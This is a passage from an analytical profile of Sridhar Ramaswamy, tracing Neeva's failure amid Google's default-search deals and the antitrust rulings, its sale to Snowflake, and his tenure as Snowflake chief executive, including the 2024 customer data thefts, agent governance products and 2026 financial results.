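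Experience with choice screens has also been mixed. Google's lawyer pointed out that DuckDuckGo, another search engine marketed on privacy, has a lower market share in Europe than in the United States, even in countries where users have had a choice screen. DuckDuckGo's chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, replied that the European screens were badly designed.

Neeva's business model made its distribution problem worse. Google pays Apple 36% of its advertising revenue from searches in Safari. At Ramaswamy's estimate of $40 to $50 in revenue per thousand US searches, that is about $14 to $18 a year for a person who makes a thousand searches. If Neeva had been the default and one user in a hundred had paid $50, it would have earned 50 cents per user. A search engine without advertisements could afford to pay for a place on a list, but it had almost no chance of outbidding Google for the default.

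### The rulings

In August 2024, Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive distribution agreements (summarised in US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The ruling broadly agrees with what Ramaswamy said about default agreements, but it doesn't settle why Neeva failed. Plaintiffs in such cases must show that the conduct could reasonably be expected to help preserve a monopoly, but they don't have to prove that a particular rival would have survived without it.

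In his remedies decision of 2 September 2025, Mehta banned exclusive distribution agreements and ordered Google to share some of its index and user data with qualifying competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and allowed it to keep paying for default placement. A technical committee will help enforce the judgment, which lasts six years (extract in Picker 2025, *Antitrust*).

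The shared data would have saved a company like Neeva time and money on a problem that Ramaswamy said Neeva had largely solved. The ban on exclusivity would have been more useful, because it might have changed the answer the carrier's lawyers gave. But a browser maker that depends on Google's payments still has a reason to leave things as they are.

The remedies were before a US appeals court in August 2026. DuckDuckGo argued in a brief that Google's exclusive contracts had such a pervasive effect that rivals couldn't reach the necessary scale even with a clearly different product, according to MLex's *DuckDuckGo says Google hampered ability to build out privacy-focused search* (2026). Ramaswamy had told Mehta much the same about Neeva three years earlier.

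### The sale to Snowflake

Three days before Neeva announced the closure, reports emerged that it was in talks about a sale with Snowflake and Snowflake's competitor Databricks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google search competitor Neeva shuts down to focus on enterprise* (2023). The founders said they were moving to a new focus, and Snowflake announced the purchase within days.

Businesses could use what Neeva had built. A company that wants a language model to answer questions about its own documents has to find the right ones first, and it can't tolerate invented answers. Ramaswamy testified that Snowflake wanted both the technology and the staff, who were experts in crawling, search and language models. By the end of June, the Neeva team was giving demonstrations at Snowflake's annual conference. Ramaswamy told Fortune that he hoped to have a private preview ready for customers within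 a few months (*Google's former ad boss Sridhar Ramaswamy is pivoting from consumer search*, 2023).

Snowflake's quarterly report for the period to 31 July 2023 gives the price of Neeva as $185.4 million in cash. Google's lawyer read the figure out in court after Ramaswamy declined to disclose it. The amount in the report was preliminary, but Ramaswamy said accounting adjustments would change it only slightly.

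The lawyer suggested that this was at least a twofold return, since Neeva had raised about $80 million. Ramaswamy disagreed. Venture investors usually have the right to get their money back before anyone else is paid, and he said Neeva's investors got back only what they had put in because the price was below the last round's $300 million valuation. The rest, which would be roughly $100 million, went to holders of common shares, meaning Neeva's employees and Ramaswamy himself. He told the court that in venture investing this "is not considered a success", but that it was "not a complete failure" either.

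## Snowflake, 2023 to December 2026

Snowflake sells a cloud data warehouse, which it runs on computers rented from providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. Customers can analyse their data, share it with other companies or build applications on it.

Customers buy units called credits and use them over a contract period, as the investor Harsh Patel explains in a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Snowflake. The company counts the money as revenue only when a customer uses the credits. If a customer commits to $3 million over three years and uses $800,000 in the first, Snowflake records $800,000 of product revenue that year. The other $2.2 million is contracted revenue that it hasn't yet earned.

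Snowflake's income therefore depends on how much work its customers run. This makes Snowflake more exposed to the economy than a company that charges fixed annual fees, according to *Snowflake melts after its CEO steps down* (2024), a market note from Briefing.com. Improvements to the product can also reduce income. If a faster chip cuts a nightly job from ten credits to eight, Snowflake earns 20% less from that job unless the customer finds more work to run.

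Ramaswamy considers this a strength. "We have to show value to make money," he told Herrera (2026), in *Snowflake CEO says monster quarter shows why software firms need new pricing*. He predicted that software companies that charge per employee would struggle to justify their prices as AI took on more work. Charging by use avoids the problem he described at Google, where advertisers paid and users put up with the results, but it also means that Snowflake gets paid for wasteful work, at least until the customer notices.

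### Head of AI, then chief executive

Ramaswamy became senior vice president for AI when Snowflake bought Neeva in May 2023. He led the launch of Cortex, which lets customers use AI on data in Snowflake without running the models themselves. He called it "our managed AI and search layer", according to Constellation Research's *Snowflake's Slootman steps down as CEO, technologist Ramaswamy takes over* (2024). Neeva's technology and staff were well suited to the search part.

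Most of this was still unfinished in February 2024. Cortex was available only to selected customers, and hundreds of others were waiting for Document AI, a related product that extracts structured data from documents. Ramaswamy said he had talked to customers about generative AI more than 100 times in the previous year.

On 28 February 2024, Snowflake (2024) announced that Frank Slootman was retiring as chief executive and that Ramaswamy would replace him immediately. Slootman had run the company since 2019 and remained chairman. In June 2023, he had publicly denied rumours of his departure.

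On that day's earnings call, Slootman said the board had no fixed timetable for a succession but had been looking for an opportunity, which Ramaswamy's arrival with Neeva provided. He said generative AI meant that Snowflake needed "a hard-driving technologist". "We didn't have to," he said of the change. "We did it because we wanted to" (Mollman, 2024, *Frank Slootman, who saw his CEO role as ‘insanely confrontational’*).

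Stratechery later described Ramaswamy's mandate as refocusing Snowflake on products, especially AI. But the day he was appointed, he told analysts that he didn't think the job needed "a new strategy". The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because Snowflake's existing AI plans were largely his own. Within three months, Snowflake had changed its description of itself from the "Data Cloud" to the "AI Data Cloud", Fortune reported.

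### Why the shares fell

Snowflake announced the succession together with its results and a forecast well below analysts' expectations. Its shares fell more than 20% in late trading that evening, according to Reuters' *Snowflake forecasts weak first-quarter product revenue, shares slump* (2024). They closed the next day down 18% at $188.28, the company's worst one-day fall, as Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Tumbles the Most Ever After CEO Exit, Weak Outlook* (2024) reported. The estimates in the table come from Bloomberg Law, NBC San Diego and, for the full year, Patel's complaint.

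| Measure | Snowflake's forecast | Analysts' expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Product revenue, next quarter | $745–750 million | $759 million or $769.5 million |
| Adjusted operating margin, next quarter | 3% | 7.2% |
| Growth in product revenue, full year | 22% | about 30% |

Growth of 22% instead of 30% would reduce the year's product revenue by only about 6%. But investors also valued Snowflake on the growth they expected in later years. The company had a long-standing target of $10 billion in product revenue in its 2029 financial year. After a year at $3.25 billion, it would have had to grow by about 32% a year for four years to reach it. The finance chief, Michael Scarpelli, said on the call that Snowflake would stop using its previous targets to guide outside expectations, though it was still working towards $10 billion internally.

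Scarpelli blamed more efficient software, lower storage prices and Iceberg Tables, an open format that lets customers keep their data outside Snowflake. He deliberately kept the forecast cautious by leaving out any extra business these changes might bring in.

Investors learned of the forecast and Slootman's departure at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects on the share price. Morgan Stanley's analysts cited both when they downgraded the shares. Macquarie's analysts upgraded them and wrote that they liked Ramaswamy as chief executive. Patel blames the forecast, but he has a legal reason to, because he claims in his lawsuit that Snowflake, Slootman and Scarpelli hid those pressures on revenue from investors. Ramaswamy is not a defendant. The forecast probably accounts for most of the fall, since it directly lowered the growth that supported the share price, while analysts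 disagreed about whether the succession was bad news.

### The customer data thefts

Ramaswamy's first crisis as chief executive began within two months. Criminals were logging in to Snowflake customers' accounts, copying their data and demanding money. The earliest evidence of the break-ins dates from 14 April 2024, according to CyberScoop. Snowflake and Mandiant, the security company that investigated, told about 165 organisations that they might have been exposed. The victims included Santander and the owner of Ticketmaster.

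Mandiant traced every incident it handled to customers' stolen login details, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reported. Password-stealing malware had collected most of these from computers that Snowflake didn't own, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. Some of the passwords were several years old and still worked. The accounts also lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

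Snowflake (2024) said it had found no evidence that a breach, vulnerability or misconfiguration of its own platform had caused the thefts. At the company's annual conference in early June, Ramaswamy said "we have to do something about this" and that Snowflake planned to require multifactor authentication, according to Runtime's *Snowflake CEO*. Until then, the company had only urged customers to turn it on.

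A letter published in July by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (U.S. Senate, 2024) listed the customers' basic security failures and said that Snowflake and clients such as AT&T and Ticketmaster had avoided taking direct responsibility.

The investigators' findings support Snowflake's claim that nobody broke into its platform, but Snowflake had let customers protect very large amounts of personal data with only a password. Eight months earlier, Ramaswamy had testified about the power of defaults in search. Companies setting up a database are more careful than people choosing a search engine, but many of them had evidently also kept the default setting.

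### What makes business AI trustworthy

Ramaswamy's account of trustworthy AI has more to do with data than with language models. When he introduced several new products in November 2026, he said an AI agent has to know "what the data means, which data to trust, and what it's allowed to do". *Snowflake expands agentic AI platform with business context and governance tools* (Dotson, 2026) describes the products.

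Snowflake has two main agents. CoCo writes code for data teams, and CoWork answers questions and carries out tasks for other office workers. Suppose a sales manager asks CoWork how many active customers their company lost in Germany last quarter. Finance may count anyone who paid in the last 90 days as active, while marketing counts anyone who logged in. Agents using different definitions could give conflicting answers from the same accurate data.

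Ramaswamy described the parts that deal with this on the December 2026 earnings call, according to 金融界's *Snowflake(SNOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a report in Chinese. He listed them separately, so the order here is an inference:

1. The Business Ontology, a set of definitions that the company has approved, settles what "active customer" means. If nobody has recorded a definition, a system called Cortex Sense tries to infer one.
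2. A semantic view turns the definition into a calculation on the company's data.
3. Horizon, Snowflake's data governance system, applies the company's rules about who may see and use the data.
4. CoWork sends the task to a suitable language model, which writes the answer.

The language model therefore has much less to guess. The approach is weakest where a definition is missing, because an inferred definition can look correct when it is wrong. The Business Ontology was also still in private preview in November, so most customers couldn't use it.

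Access rules matter more once agents can act as well as answer. If the manager isn't allowed to see German salaries, an agent working for her shouldn't be able to see them either. In July 2026 Snowflake launched Cortex AI Gateway, a single point through which a company can monitor and control its agents. The November additions detect abuse, trace what an agent did, limit its spending and give it an isolated place to run code. As the 2024 thefts showed, access rules don't stop someone who logs in with a stolen password. The thief gets whatever access the real user has, and could use that user's agents too.

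In his Sequoia Capital interview, Ramaswamy said that OpenAI's GPT-4 on its own reached "45-odd percent reliability" on questions about a company's data, while Snowflake's system was "well in the 90s" and aiming for 99%. Snowflake reached that level by restricting the subject matter and treating the task as "more of a software engineering problem". This presumably means rerunning questions with known answers after every change, as engineers rerun tests on other software.

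These are his own figures for his own product. They compare a general model with a system built for a restricted set of questions, and newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4. The gap between 95% and 99% also matters more when a report contains several figures. If each of ten figures is independently 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. At 99%, it is about 90%. A manager can't easily check a total calculated from millions of records, whereas Neeva's users could check a sentence by opening the cited page.

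### Jobs, permissions and model makers

In June 2026, Ramaswamy told Brady that "there are many jobs that are simply not needed" and that companies would need new ones (*Snowflake CEO says there's a big myth*, 2026). He said everyone understands this in general "except when it comes to the team that they are leading". He thought young recruits had an advantage because they have "no good old days" to miss. He also criticised Google for calling itself an engineering or product company, which he felt had belittled other employees.

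Snowflake added a net 353 employees in the first nine months of its 2027 financial year, compared with about 1,200 in the same period a year earlier. Management presented the slowdown as a way to offset rising cloud costs, so it is only weak evidence that AI was replacing staff.

When Herrera asked him about Anthropic's Mythos, a highly autonomous model, Ramaswamy argued that responsible companies should be able to use such systems to scan their own software for security flaws. He called himself "very paranoid" about knowing what coding agents were doing and about the permissions he gave them. He saw risk, much like business data, as something each company manages through access and supervision. These remarks leave open whether governments should regulate the models themselves.

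Ramaswamy wants Snowflake to be the place where people direct their agents, and compared this "control plane" to "the new browser". He had learned at Neeva how much depends on who controls the browser. But Snowflake relies on other companies for the models. It offers several, including open models that anyone can run, and automatically sends each task to a suitable one. This makes it less dependent on any single supplier, but it still has to pay for the models. His plans to reduce this cost include negotiating lower prices and running open models on Snowflake's own chips.

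Snowflake depends even more on cloud providers. Amazon accounts for more than 70% of its operations, and in May 2026 Snowflake agreed to pay Amazon $6 billion over five years for its Graviton chips. In December it committed to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's Azure cloud over about five years, on top of an earlier $1 billion commitment (Estrada, 2026, *Snowflake names new CFO while boosting forecast on 45% product revenue growth*).

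### The quarter to 31 October 2026

Snowflake's growth was accelerating. The earlier figures in the table are mostly from Snowflake, and the later ones from 金融界 and Wheatley's *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss* (2026).

| Measure | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product revenue | $1.16 billion | $1.68 billion |
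| Growth in product revenue over a year | 29% | 45% |
| Contracted revenue not yet earned | $7.88 billion | $9.57 billion |
| Growth in contracted revenue over a year | 37% | 21% |
| Adjusted gross margin on products | 76% | 72.6% |
| Net loss | $294 million | $228.8 million |

Adjusted earnings, which exclude costs such as share-based pay, were 57 cents a share, below the 60 cents analysts had expected. Contracted revenue was also below their estimate of $10.19 billion. The shares still rose about 10% in late trading because Snowflake raised its forecast for the year's product revenue from $6.07 billion to $6.23 billion.

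That forecast puts Snowflake back within reach of $10 billion in its 2029 financial year, a target it stopped promoting in 2024. It would need to grow from $6.23 billion by about 27% a year for two years, compared with the 39% it expects this year.

The contracted revenue is less encouraging, because customers increased their use of Snowflake much faster than their commitments to it. At October's rate, they would use up everything they had contracted for in about 17 months, compared with 20 months a year earlier. They may be using more than they planned and may sign larger contracts later, but they also have more freedom to cut back.

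AI work is also less profitable than Snowflake's older business. Snowflake now expects a full-year gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product) of 73.5%, a reduction that EconoTimes' *Snowflake Raises Fiscal 2027 Product-Revenue Guidance to $6.232 Billion* (2026) also reported. Each dollar of product revenue added since the previous October brought in about 65 cents of gross profit, compared with 76 cents for the average dollar a year earlier. Management said it was putting adoption of CoCo and CoWork first and would improve margins gradually.

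Brad Floering, who had worked at Snowflake since 2017, became finance chief on 1 December. He replaced Brian Robins, who left for personal reasons after little more than a year. Floering is the third finance chief to serve under Ramaswamy, who has been chief executive for less than three years.

### The flywheel and other explanations

Ramaswamy attributes the growth to a "flywheel". He says companies that want to use AI move more data into Snowflake, while CoCo and CoWork bring in new users and new kinds of work, and customers who adopt AI then use more of the platform.

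The number of accounts using the agents is growing quickly. CoCo had more than 12,100 accounts by December, and Cortex Code, which seems to be its old name, had more than 7,100 in May. CoWork had 8,500 accounts, over 2,700 of them new that quarter. People who used Snowflake only through CoWork accounted for 21% of user growth that quarter, up from 5% the quarter before. This is good evidence that CoWork reaches people outside data teams, although accounts and users can be counted even if they use the agents very little.

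It is harder to show that these products drive spending. Customers from a year earlier had increased their spending by 29%, while product revenue grew by 37% over the same twelve months, so existing customers accounted for more than three-quarters of the growth. This growth fits the flywheel, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that companies everywhere are spending more on AI and need well-organised data to use it. Snowflake would then have gained even if its own agents were ordinary. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst quoted by Gayton (2026) in *Insights about enterprise AI in production*, saw an opportunity for any company that could become "the connector piece" between business data and AI models.

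A better test would be whether customers who adopt CoWork later spend more than similar customers who don't. Snowflake's examples are suggestive. Cisco used CoCo to finish moving 1.2 petabytes of data a year early, and the travel company Flix replaced a set of business applications with CoWork. But Snowflake chose these examples, and customers who are already expanding are the most likely to try new products.

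Databricks, which had also discussed buying Neeva, is pursuing the same business users, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Snowflake CEO Ramaswamy explains CoWork and the AI flywheel bet* (2026). Competition is a particular problem for the flywheel because customers can now keep their data outside Snowflake in open formats such as Iceberg, which makes it easier to use a rival's agent. The access rules and business definitions that Ramaswamy says make agents trustworthy may also give customers who have spent months setting them up in Snowflake a reason to stay.
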